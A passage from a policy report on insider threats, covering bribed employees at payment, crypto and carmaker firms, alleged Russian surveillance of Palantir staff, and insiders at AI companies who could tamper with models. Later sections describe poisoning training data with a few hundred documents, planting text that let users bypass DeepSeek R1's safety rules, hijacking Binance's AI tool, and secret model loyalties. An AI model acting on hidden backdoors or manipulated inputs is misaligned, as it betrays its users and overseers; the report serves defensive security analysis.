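and BMP's loss alone was about 36,000 times the bribe. Both ratios use the gross loss. BMP said it recovered 160 million reais, and subtracting that from the total brings the ratio down to about 43,500.

The gang's profit was much smaller than the loss. By an early estimate, the thieves converted between 160 and 220 million reais into cryptocurrency, 11,000 to 15,000 times the bribe. They also had to pay the people who moved the money. In October, police arrested 19 people in Brazil, six in Spain and one in Argentina, and the authorities ordered up to 640 million reais frozen.

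The bribe is the least certain number in the calculation, because it comes from Roque's own statement and he had reason to understate it. But even if he took ten times as much, the loss would still be more than 5,000 times the bribe. He seems to have sold his access without asking for a share of what it could bring in.

### Coinbase's outsourced support desk

Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer records. At least some of the agents worked in Indore, India, for TaskUs, a Texas company that runs customer service for technology firms. Such agents typically earn $500 to $700 a month, according to teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center*. The bribed agents could see names, addresses and bank details, which a thief can use to pose convincingly as Coinbase and talk a customer into handing over cryptocurrency.

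The $500,000 figure is less well supported than the Brazilian one. It comes from lawyers for customers suing TaskUs, according to Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K*. If it is right, the bribes equaled at least 59 years' pay for one agent, though several people presumably shared them. Fortune (2025) reported that the suit also alleges one employee in Indore began stealing data in September 2024. Agents apparently photographed their screens with their own phones, which leaves no trace in a company's network logs.

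Coinbase first estimated that the breach, which affected 69,461 people, would cost it between $180 million and $400 million in repairs and reimbursement. Digital Money Box wrongly describes this estimate as the sum stolen from customers. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase claims arrest in the $355 million insider extortion scheme* adds up the costs that Coinbase then recorded, which were $307 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $48 million in the third. The total of $355 million is 710 times the alleged bribes.

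The criminals also demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Coinbase said it discovered the insiders' wrongdoing on 11 May, but Shome (2025), in *Coinbase Knew About the Recently Disclosed Data Leak Since January*, relays a Reuters report that the company had known of a leak for months. Both accounts could be right if Coinbase caught one agent in January and did not realise until May how many others had taken bribes.

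TaskUs dismissed two employees and closed a support unit of 226 people, according to *Coinbase Data Breach Leads to Support Agent’s Arrest in India* (Today's General Counsel). Closing the unit may have been prudent if nobody could tell who else had taken money. But it also showed outsourced workers elsewhere that they might lose their own jobs if they reported a corrupt colleague.

### The Tesla employee who said no

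Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, sent a WhatsApp message in July 2020 to a Tesla employee in Nevada whom he had met four years earlier. Fortune (2020) reported that the employee was a Russian immigrant with no criminal record. According to an FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), Kriuchkov then flew to the United States, drove to Nevada and took the employee and two of his friends on a trip to Lake Tahoe, where he paid for everything and tried to stay out of the photographs.

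On 3 August the two men drank in a bar until closing time. Kriuchkov put their phones out of reach and explained that he worked for a group that paid employees to introduce malicious software into their companies' networks. An attack from outside would distract Tesla's security staff while the software copied data, and the group would then demand a ransom. He offered $500,000 in cash or bitcoin.

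The employee reported the offer to Tesla's security office, which contacted the FBI. On 7 August, four days after the evening in the bar, agents watched the next meeting and recorded it with the employee's consent.

The original offer to the Tesla employee was $500,000. The employee named a figure of $1 million in the recorded meeting on 7 August, and the group agreed to it eleven days later. Most accounts give the offer as $1 million, but SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* reports that the judge used the original $500,000 at sentencing.

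The haggling gave the FBI time to gather evidence. The employee asked for $50,000 in advance, and Kriuchkov had to consult his partners, which led to more recorded meetings and two calls with accomplices. When the group agreed to send roughly $10,000 in bitcoin, the FBI told the employee not to let Kriuchkov set up the account, so that agents could do it and have access. The group never sent the money because it had become busy with another target. Agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles as he headed for an airport.

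He pleaded guilty and received a ten-month sentence, most of which he had already served. He also had to pay about $14,825 for the time Tesla spent on the matter. The court papers identify his partners only by nicknames or by names the FBI could not confirm. The report protected Tesla, but it may have had little effect on the group.

Kriuchkov said the group hoped to get $4 million from Tesla, which would cover the $1 million it offered the employee. The boss would take $2 million, the custom-made software cost $250,000, and Kriuchkov's own fee fell from $500,000 to $250,000 once the employee's price went up. A ransom gang can't sensibly pay an insider more than it expects to collect, but this one doubled its first offer within about two weeks, so a first offer is a poor guide to what an attacker will pay.

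| Position | Employer | Sum offered or paid | Loss caused | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior technician | C&M Software, possibly through a subcontractor | 15,000 reais paid (about $2,700) | 813 million reais (about $151 million) | Another bank asked about a transfer |
| Customer support agents | TaskUs, a subcontractor of Coinbase | $500,000 paid, according to a lawsuit | $355 million in recorded costs | Coinbase disclosed it in May 2025, after a ransom demand |
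| Employee in Nevada | Tesla | $500,000 offered, later $1 million; nothing paid | About $14,825 | The employee reported it |

### Why he could report it

According to the affidavit, the employee acted out of patriotism towards the United States and a sense of obligation to Tesla. He neither asked for nor received money or help with his immigration status. Employers can't easily create such loyalty when they need it, but other circumstances in the case made it easier for him to act on it.

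The Tesla employee had done nothing wrong yet. Kriuchkov proposed the whole crime at the start and told him to think it over for a few days, whereas the Brazilian gang began by asking for a password. The employee also had WhatsApp messages that supported his story, and he could take them to a security office that, unlike Williams at Trenchant, had no stake in the outcome.

Kriuchkov also tried to persuade the employee to keep quiet. He said the group's technicians would make sure nobody could trace the software to the employee, and could even make it look like the work of a colleague he disliked. He claimed that an insider from the group's oldest job, three and a half years earlier, still worked for the company he had betrayed. Nothing in the case confirms what Kriuchkov said.

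### Refusals that leave no record

Court cases are a biased sample of bribery attempts, because a bribe that works may lead to a theft, a lawsuit and arrests, while a refusal that the employee never reports leaves researchers nothing to count. The Tesla case became public only because the refusal led to an arrest. Kriuchkov mentioned another project that failed because of the insider, without saying whether that person had refused, lost their nerve or made a mistake. Nobody has published how many people the Brazilian gang approached before Roque, or how many of the 226 people in the TaskUs unit turned money down.

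So the three cases cannot show what share of employees would accept a bribe. A simple model does show why the share who report matters so much. Suppose an attacker approaches employees one after another until one accepts or one reports the approach. Let *p* be the chance that a given employee accepts, *q* the chance that they report, and let everyone else refuse and keep quiet. With plenty of people to try, the attacker's chance of success is

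*p* / (*p* + *q*)

If 5% of people would accept a bribe and 20% would report it, the attacker succeeds one time in five. If only 5% would report it, the chance rises to one in two, even though no more people would accept. People who refuse and keep quiet don't affect these odds, because the attacker moves on to the next person.

Silent refusals do help when few people have the access an attacker needs. With the same 5% and 20% but only five engineers to approach, the chance of success falls from 20% to about 15%, because the attacker may run out of candidates. These percentages are invented, and a real attacker would choose the most promising person first. But the model suggests an organisation can gain a lot by making reporting easy and safe, even if it can't make its staff more honest.

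### From a payment network to a patrol fleet

The mismatch between pay and access is the part of these cases that applies best to enforcement systems. An employer pays a technician or a support agent the going rate for the job, which has little to do with the damage that person could do. The same may be true of the people who label pictures for a drone's vision model, or a contractor who maintains the build system. Outsourcing makes this worse because the organisation that would suffer the damage does not choose the staff or hear their complaints.

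C&M's clients in the payment system depended on one supplier that, if Apura is right, held their signing keys. Several drone makers might also depend on one firm for a model or a chip.

The prices apply much less well to military engineers. Roque risked a prosecution for fraud, while an engineer who sells access to a weapon may face decades in prison or, in some countries, execution. The harsher penalties should raise the price and will deter some people altogether. Williams, who had a far better salary and more to lose, received about $1.3 million. Armies also vet people with access to secret systems. Vetting might not have stopped Roque, since no public account mentions earlier dishonesty and a few thousand dollars in cash can stay out of bank records. A subcontractor who labels ordinary pictures of trucks may never be vetted.

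A state can pay more than a gang because it does not need to make a profit. The Tesla plotters would have given up a quarter of their expected ransom. A government that wanted to stop another country's drones from working during an invasion would not be limited by a ransom, and it could also offer protection or threaten relatives. Roque's $2,700 suggests how small a bribe can be when the insider is poorly paid and fears little, but it is not an estimate of what a cleared engineer would accept.

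Banks also find out quickly that something is wrong, because money that leaves one account arrives in another. In Brazil, someone at the receiving end phoned within two hours of the first transfer out of BMP's account. A backdoor in a drone, however, causes no loss until whoever controls it uses it.

The thieves chose the middle of the night, probably because fewer people would be watching. When the central bank let C&M resume Pix transfers, it allowed them only on weekdays between 6:30 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. An army could likewise have its drones accept updates only at set hours, when staff from outside the supplier are on duty. That would hinder an insider who had to sneak in a file quickly, but not one who had spent months altering the training data.

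## The alleged Russian surveillance of Silicon Valley defence engineers in 2026

On 18 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian. Prosecutors accuse him of photographing, following and gathering information on employees of a technology and defence company with an office in Palo Alto, California. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the evidence. The alleged surveillance could have been preparation for theft or recruitment, but the charges do not include tampering with the company's software.

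Prosecutors have not named the company but describe it as a large, publicly traded business whose software Ukraine is using in its war with Russia, according to *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026). *DOJ accuses Russian national of spying on and harassing Palantir employees* (Moon, 2026) identifies it as Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. Reuters and the BBC's Russian service also identify it as Palantir, according to Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026). Palantir did not respond to Martin's request for comment.

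Ukraine's Defence Ministry said in May 2026 that Palantir's technology was supporting strikes deep inside Russia, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* (2026). If the company in the case is Palantir, its engineers work much closer to an enforcement system than Brazil's payment technicians or Coinbase's support agents do.

### From Kamchatka to a café in Palo Alto

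D'iu comes from Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. According to The Insider, he had worked in fitness clubs, tattoo parlours and transport. His mother told the BBC that he had trained as a lawyer and left home about a year earlier, saying he had found work as a security guard. Nothing in this history suggests that he knew much about software.

Prosecutors say unidentified people recruited the accused man through the messaging app Telegram. He was never an insider at the company. His contacts told him that he was working for "the Motherland" and that the company was supplying weapons to Ukraine. He flew from Turkey to Mexico in June and asked a Russian-language Facebook group for help crossing the American border, according to Associated Press' *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026).

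His first assignments were at a Starbucks and another café a short walk from Palantir's office. He had to identify the employees among the customers and photograph their laptop screens. Martin reports that he also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, in order to "collect data from any Company employees in range". These sessions lasted from a few minutes to three hours. Once he left the laptop somewhere in the middle of the night and retrieved it later.

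Such equipment can record wireless traffic or imitate a café's network. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, but someone who joins a false network may still type a password into a fake login page. The court filings do not say whether D'iu's handlers obtained any employee data. According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, Bloomberg reported that no confidential Palantir information had leaked.

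D'iu's handlers then gave him assignments at employees' homes. They sent him what the filings call "target packages", which listed the relatives, career histories, home addresses and "strengths and weaknesses" of particular employees, including one executive. D'iu posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there. He also searched for addresses himself, but the handlers seem to have done much of the research and left him to confirm it in person. All four addresses in their messages belonged to employees.

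### The 30-mile pursuit

On 3 September, prosecutors say, D'iu followed a woman who worked for the company as she drove from the Palo Alto office towards San Francisco. *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026) describes how she took back roads and turned unpredictably to lose him. He stayed behind her for nearly 30 miles, making illegal turns and running a red light. She called 911, and he gave up when she went to the police for help.

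Police traced the car, a rented Lexus, and contacted D'iu through the driving licence he had used to hire it. He told them he had wanted to ask the woman on a date. Palantir's security cameras had recorded the same car outside the office on earlier days, and the footage may show him trying to follow two other employees.

On his handlers' orders, D'iu changed cars, bought a new SIM card and left for Nevada. He returned several weeks later. The handlers arranged for false papers to be sent to him from Kyrgyzstan, including a genuine American passport that had been stolen from a woman in New York and now carried his photograph. The FBI intercepted the papers and arrested him on 30 October, eight weeks after the pursuit. In his home, agents found $18,035 in cash, two laptops and a notebook with ten handwritten addresses, many of which belonged to employees.

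As in the Tesla case, an honest employee exposed the operation, but she had to decide alone, in traffic, whether the car behind her was a threat. The company's camera footage then provided evidence that the incident she reported was part of a pattern.

### Three payments of $15,000

According to the affidavit the FBI filed in support of the charges, D'iu received $45,000 in three cash payments. He would photograph a dollar bill and send its serial number to his handlers, and the courier would check the number on D'iu's bill before handing over the money. Britain's National Crime Agency has documented the same system among couriers for Russian money-laundering networks.

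D'iu was paid about 17 times what Roque, the Brazilian technician, admitted taking for his login and help, although Roque could get into a payment system and D'iu could only stand near people who had access. Spies may therefore find it cheaper to bribe an insider than to watch one, if they already know whom to ask. The comparison is rough, because D'iu was paid for months of work in a foreign country and may have had to live on the money.

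The FBI says the case fits Russian intelligence services' growing use of criminals and other "disposable agents". If the affidavit is right, D'iu was careless and used accounts in his own name to search for the company, employees' addresses and ways around border checkpoints. But his arrest did his handlers little harm, because they had dealt with him through Telegram and couriers. The KGB could watch the American embassy for the officers who met Tolkachev, but the FBI would have learned nothing about D'iu by watching Russian diplomats if none of them met him.

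### What prosecutors still have to prove

The evidence that somebody spied on the employees looks strong, and includes the notebook, the camera footage and photographs of the employees' screens. The link to the Russian government is harder to assess from what is public. The Associated Press noted that it was not clear who had given D'iu his orders. Anyone on Telegram can claim to speak for Russia, and a resemblance to earlier Russian operations suggests a link but does not prove one. A senior FBI official, Roman Rozhavsky, said without qualification that the Russian government had recruited, directed and funded D'iu, so the prosecutors may have evidence they have not yet disclosed.

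D'iu could receive up to 21 years, 15 of which depend on the allegation that he worked for a foreign government. He faces up to ten years for acting as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general and up to five for conspiring to do so, according to Miller, in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. The other two charges, interstate stalking and identity document fraud, do not depend on whom he worked for.

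D'iu entered his plea on 24 November and remains in custody. His next hearing is on 17 December, according to RIA Novosti, which cited court documents.

### What a target package is for

A list of an engineer's relatives, past jobs and weaknesses would be useful to a recruiter. Kriuchkov already knew the Tesla employee, but an intelligence service without such a contact has to find out from a distance who is in debt or resents the company. That may be why the handlers wanted an assessment of each person's character. But the published accounts describe no offer to any employee, and D'iu would have been an odd choice to make such an offer.

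The same information could be used to pressure an engineer. Someone who knows where the engineer's parents live can threaten them, openly or by implication. Prosecutors have not reported any such threat.

The evidence for attempted intrusion is much better. D'iu's handlers gave him equipment to collect data from nearby employees, and his photographs of screens might have shown them which internal tools the staff used. A dossier would also help them write an engineer a convincing email that mentioned a former employer or a colleague. If they obtained a working login, they might not need to recruit anybody.

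Prosecutors also allege intimidation. Craig Missakian, the US attorney for the district, called the operation an attempt "to target and harass" employees because their company was helping Ukraine. The pursuit frightened the woman badly enough for a police report to mention her emotional distress. But D'iu would have had little use for a delivery driver's disguise or a story about a date if the aim was to frighten her, and may have tried to follow her home unnoticed and done it badly. The stalking charge suggests that prosecutors will argue otherwise.

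Intimidation could work even if no one steals a file. If engineers come to believe that working on military software means strangers coming to their homes, some will move to other jobs, and those who stay may be more reluctant to report trouble that could draw attention to them. Somebody may also have wanted the addresses for an attack, though D'iu is not charged with planning one.

### Fake recruiters

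Other governments approach the same workforce remotely. Google's threat intelligence group identified four main themes in attacks on the defence industry, according to a summary of its report by The Hacker News (2026). One is approaching employees directly, which includes North Korean and Iranian abuse of the hiring process.

The best-known example is Operation Dream Job, security researchers' name for a long-running North Korean campaign. A hacker poses as a recruiter for a well-known company and offers an engineer an attractive job. After some friendly messages, the hacker sends a job description or skills test that contains malicious software. If the engineer opens it on a work computer, the hacker may get into the employer's network. If the engineer opens it on a personal computer, the hacker can look for saved passwords or work documents. Breached.company, a security news site, links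 the campaign to a group called Lazarus and describes its recent operations as enhanced by AI. AI could plausibly help most with researching engineers and writing to them, work that once limited how many one operator could deceive.

Iranian spies have imitated companies' recruitment portals, according to an extract from Google's report reproduced by ThreatBeat. The extract also covers attacks on defence contractors' personal email and the threat from North Korean IT workers, who apply for remote jobs under false identities. Such a worker is more dangerous than a fake recruiter in one respect, because the employer gives him access. If a drone maker's subcontractor hired one to label training pictures, he would have inside access from his first day without having to bribe or deceive anyone but his interviewer.

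A job offer also makes a good lure because people keep it quiet. An engineer who reports a suspicious recruiter may have to admit that he was thinking of leaving. The recruiter usually contacts him on a personal account that his employer cannot see, and attacks that target staff often escape a company's normal security monitoring, according to ThreatBeat's extract.

Sham interviews also preceded the largest 2026 theft among these cases. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than four times Bybit's loss. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed the same North Korean operation as in the Bybit case. Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including the interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive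 Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and that the attackers' other steps needed no AI. When a company gives an AI tool broad access, outsiders can try to manipulate the tool much as they would an employee.

Some attackers deceive the software's users instead of targeting its engineers. Breached.company describes a group that disguised Android malware as an update for Kropyva, a combat control system used by Ukrainian forces. A signature check should stop such a file, which gives attackers a reason to target the software maker's staff.

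### Outside the guarded site

Most of the methods in the D'iu case are old. Spies have long followed people and listed their weaknesses, but the places where their targets work have changed. Phazotron's pass checks and Trenchant's offline network did not stop insiders from spying, but they made it hard for a stranger to get near the material. An engineer who works on a laptop in a café loses that protection, because a man with no clearance, no technical training and no right to be in the country can sit at the next table.

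The change may be smaller than it appears, because a company can let staff write ordinary code in a café while keeping its signing keys and its military customers' data on guarded premises. D'iu's photographs do not show whether Palantir does this. Rules about laptops would not have prevented the pursuit, since even an engineer who never works outside the office has to drive home.

One prosecution also cannot show how common such surveillance is. FBI Director Kash Patel said the bureau had made 167 counterintelligence and espionage arrests since President Trump's second term began, 53% more than in the same period under Joe Biden, according to NBC News, as cited by Maxwell. That implies about 109 arrests in the earlier period. The increase could mean more spies or more FBI agents looking for them, and the total covers far more than surveillance of engineers.

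### Advice for employers and engineers

Google advises companies to use intelligence about known attackers when they search their networks for intruders, and to design systems that can withstand a breach. According to SecurityWeek, it also wants companies to have a clearer view of their personnel and suppliers. That is awkward to carry out, because monitoring engineers' private email would catch some fake recruiters but would also show employers who was looking for another job, and good engineers might leave because of the monitoring.

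Luke McNamara of Google's threat intelligence group argues in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* that identity has become the new security boundary. This means a system should check who is connecting, and from which device, instead of trusting anyone inside the building. A physical security key that works only with the genuine login page would defeat a fake login page in a café, but it would not help if malware took over the laptop after the engineer logged in.

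The FBI gave more concrete advice on fake recruiters in a 2024 notice to the cryptocurrency industry about North Korean hackers. It told people to confirm a new contact's identity through a separate channel and not to run a recruiter's test on a company computer. Both rules would also suit drone engineers. Employers could also promise not to penalise anyone for reporting a recruiter, even if that person had meant to take the job.

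In-person surveillance calls for different precautions. A company can tell staff that if a car follows them, they should call the police and drive to them instead of home, which is roughly what the woman did. It can also keep its camera footage long enough to look for the same car on earlier days, and give employees one number to call about odd deliveries or strangers photographing screens. Each incident is easy to dismiss by itself, and an engineer who answered the door to a lost delivery driver would have had little reason to mention it at work.

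## AI companies and the staff who can alter a model

The company whose engineers D'iu allegedly followed supplies software to armies at war. Staff at AI companies often work less directly on such systems, building general models that a contractor may later use in an enforcement system. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the influence a company has over a model before handing it over. Inside the company, the people who can change the training data or the weights have that influence. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged training runs, and Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, stole confidential files by copying them.

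### Harmful changes outside the code

A reviewer can read a line of ordinary code and ask what it is for, but can't tell by looking at one of a model's billions of weights whether it belongs there. Someone can make a harmful change to the training data or the weights without altering the training program that reviewers approved.

Fingerprints can reveal that someone has swapped a finished model, but they help less during training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change at every step, so there is no stable fingerprint to compare them with. Crude damage is easier to spot because companies save copies of a model as they train it, and a sudden drop in performance stands out against the earlier copies.

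Companies also filter training data, but the filters have to be extraordinarily accurate. In the experiment with 250 malicious documents, the poisoned text came to about 287,500 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a filter catches a fraction *f* of such text, the amount an outsider has to supply for the same quantity to get through is

287,500 / (1 − *f*)

If a filter catches 99.9% of the poisoned data, an attacker would have to insert about 287 million poisoned tokens. That is still only 0.0003% of the 100 trillion training tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. They also assume that a model of that size would need no more poison than the much smaller ones in the experiment, which nobody has shown.

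Some tampering needs no insider. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, and users could then get round its safety rules. But an outsider can't be sure that such text will get through the filters on training data or have the intended effect. The later stages of training use mostly private data, and altering it usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully, because they expect attacks to come from the internet.

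### Executives and junior engineers

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely to tamper with a leading model and rate insiders "moderately likely". These categories overlap, since a state can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminal gangs because corrupting a model brings in little money compared with theft or ransom. If they are right, an offer to an AI engineer to tamper with a model is more likely to come from an intelligence service than from the kind of gang that paid Roque.

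They want executives watched especially closely because executives can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to check them. Williams had much the same advantages at Trenchant. Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly with the training data and weights and attract less notice than an executive who suddenly asks for access.

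What executives and researchers could each do to a model is a separate question from how easily someone could turn them. An executive with a fortune in company shares would be expensive to bribe, but might want a model with a secret loyalty for his own purposes. A junior researcher would probably be cheaper to bribe, but would have to get the change past colleagues. If the rules exempt either group, the safeguards on the other are easy to avoid, because an executive can give orders to a researcher and a recruiter can approach whichever group the company watches less.

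### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and gave its reasons in October, after rumours had spread online. It said he had maliciously interfered with the training of models in a research project. It denied that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips or caused tens of millions of dollars in losses, and said its commercial products and main language models were unaffected. In November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The following month, an image-generation paper on which he was lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

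The account of the damage comes mainly from ByteDance, which had reason to play it down. Even by the company's account, an intern had enough access to spoil his colleagues' work. There is no sign that anyone paid him. Banerjee and Aarne's term for this is sabotage, and people eventually investigate when training runs fail. A backdoor leaves the model working normally, so the case is better evidence of how much access a junior employee can have than of how long a hidden change would go unnoticed.

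### Linwei Ding's files

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to prosecutors cited in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. He began uploading them while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, and in 2023, while still employed by Google, he founded his own Chinese technology company.

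In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft would do so. As evidence for the espionage charges, the US Department of Justice pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach international standards in computing power. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized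 and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Williams received 87 months for selling eight tools.

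Ding is appealing, but in October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The case shows that an engineer could spend a year copying files out of one of the world's most technically capable companies. It is poor evidence of recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, though people who want stricter vetting often cite it for that.

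### The insiders outside Anthropic's standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections the company says it will apply as its models become more capable. In the 2025 version, a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal a model's weights. Until 14 May 2025, a footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). The company then changed the footnote to exclude every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider.

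Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The definition depends only on access, so an unskilled researcher who can request it counts as sophisticated. Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders, the employees who had no approved way to reach the weights.

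Anthropic's standard was for models that might help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company expected that a state able to target it specifically, for example by turning an employee, would gain little extra ability to do harm from such a model. It also said it would strengthen its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

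That argument is reasonable for a government with its own weapons laboratories. It works less well for an employee acting without a state's backing, who might sell the weights to the people the standard was meant to stop. It also does not cover a state that wants to study a model before tampering with the version an army uses.

Critics objected that Anthropic had narrowed the promise the same month it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard. They also noted that outside hackers often break in through an employee's account, so a company that isn't protected against its employees' access may be poorly protected against criminal gangs too. One critic thought executives at the cloud companies that run Claude could have the weights extracted from machines in their own data centres, and that the policy's promise to resist corporate spies covered this. A member of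 Anthropic's staff replied that the exclusion also applied to people at those companies with authorised access. Anthropic would have done better to write that into the policy.

These insiders are excluded from the promise but are still subject to controls. Anthropic says that anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission then expires. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft.

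Neither measure does much to prevent tampering with training data, because someone who alters examples does not have to copy anything out and may never need to access the weights. Anthropic's additional reviews of some code changes are more relevant, but a code reviewer would not see a poisoned example. Banerjee and Aarne recommend more suitable measures, such as a second person's approval for any change to a dataset, storage that keeps the old version, and tests that plant known bad examples to see whether the filters still catch them.

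The 2025 footnote comes from an old version of a policy that Anthropic rewrote in full in February 2026. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. The company now publishes reports that estimate the risks from its models, along with a plan of safety goals. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can ask for outside review of those reports and has to approve the reviewers. None of the changes listed in Anthropic's log of the new versions involves insiders. The company did add channels for staff to report breaches of the policy or ask informally whether something is a breach. These channels could matter more than the wording of a footnote, since a colleague is often best placed to notice that something is wrong.

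### Other companies' rules and the White House accord

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) takes its security levels from the research institute RAND and recommends higher ones for models that can speed up or automate AI research. RAND describes the third of its five levels as likely to stop criminal gangs and insiders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold.

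Like Anthropic's 2025 standard, both tie the level of protection to how dangerous a model's abilities are. That is a poor fit for enforcement systems. A vision model that tells farm trucks from military ones would not help anyone make a weapon or automate research, so it might never qualify for strict controls, even if ten thousand armed drones depended on it.

The American government is now asking for common standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

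It is not yet clear whether the standards will cover staff vetting. A rule that two people must approve any change to a model would fit easily under "internal controls", and an auditor could check the records. Background checks fit less easily, because an auditor can confirm that a company carried one out but can't easily tell whether it reached the right conclusion. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a modest step that would work whether or not the standards cover vetting. Companies would summarise their background checks for high-risk jobs and disclose breaches of security rules, including innocent ones.

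### Clearances for AI researchers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from AI companies, contains the most detailed proposal for private vetting. The standard is meant to withstand a foreign operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Each company would give every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the long form on which applicants for American security clearances disclose their past, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the highest level, nobody could enter the most sensitive rooms without a second authorised person.

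A company can check court records and interview referees, but it can't search intelligence files for a recruit's foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting has inherent limits and may not be enough without the government's help. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe two ways the government could help. It could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The experts they consulted ranked government vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not put it among the ten most important measures.

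Gekker and colleagues cite Ding as someone convicted of stealing secrets for China's benefit. Their agenda appeared in July 2026, a month before the judge overturned that part of the verdict. A background check when Google hired him would probably have found nothing, since he began copying files three years later. A rule requiring him to report outside jobs might have helped, but only if he had obeyed it or someone had checked.

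These measures would burden foreign-born staff most. Formal American clearances generally require citizenship, so requiring them would shut many researchers out of the most sensitive work. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had come from China, slightly more than had come from the United States. Selected checks would exclude fewer people, but would still tend to flag anyone with parents abroad.

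An employee with relatives abroad is vulnerable because a foreign government can threaten those relatives, but having them is not evidence of dishonesty. The Tesla employee who reported Kriuchkov was a Russian immigrant, and a rule against Russian contacts might have kept him out of the job. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict vetting slows research and makes a company less attractive to the best people. It can also send them to a rival. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California. Five years later it let him leave for China, where he went on to lead its missile programme.

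Vetting is easier to defend if it closely matches each person's access. A company could reserve the most intrusive checks for the few people who can change training data or release a model without anyone else's approval, and could shrink that group by requiring two people to approve such actions. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that even the best personnel security would not reliably catch foreign agents.

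### Between 500 and 2,000 people

Banerjee, writing alone in 2026, roughly guessed that there are 500 to 2,000 possible masters of a model with a secret loyalty. He counted them so that testers would know whose names to try. About 25 are high priorities, mainly senior officials of various governments and the heads of AI companies. The rest are people at the leading companies with technical access to training. Because these insiders make up nearly all of the total, it is also a rough guess at how many people a recruiter might approach.

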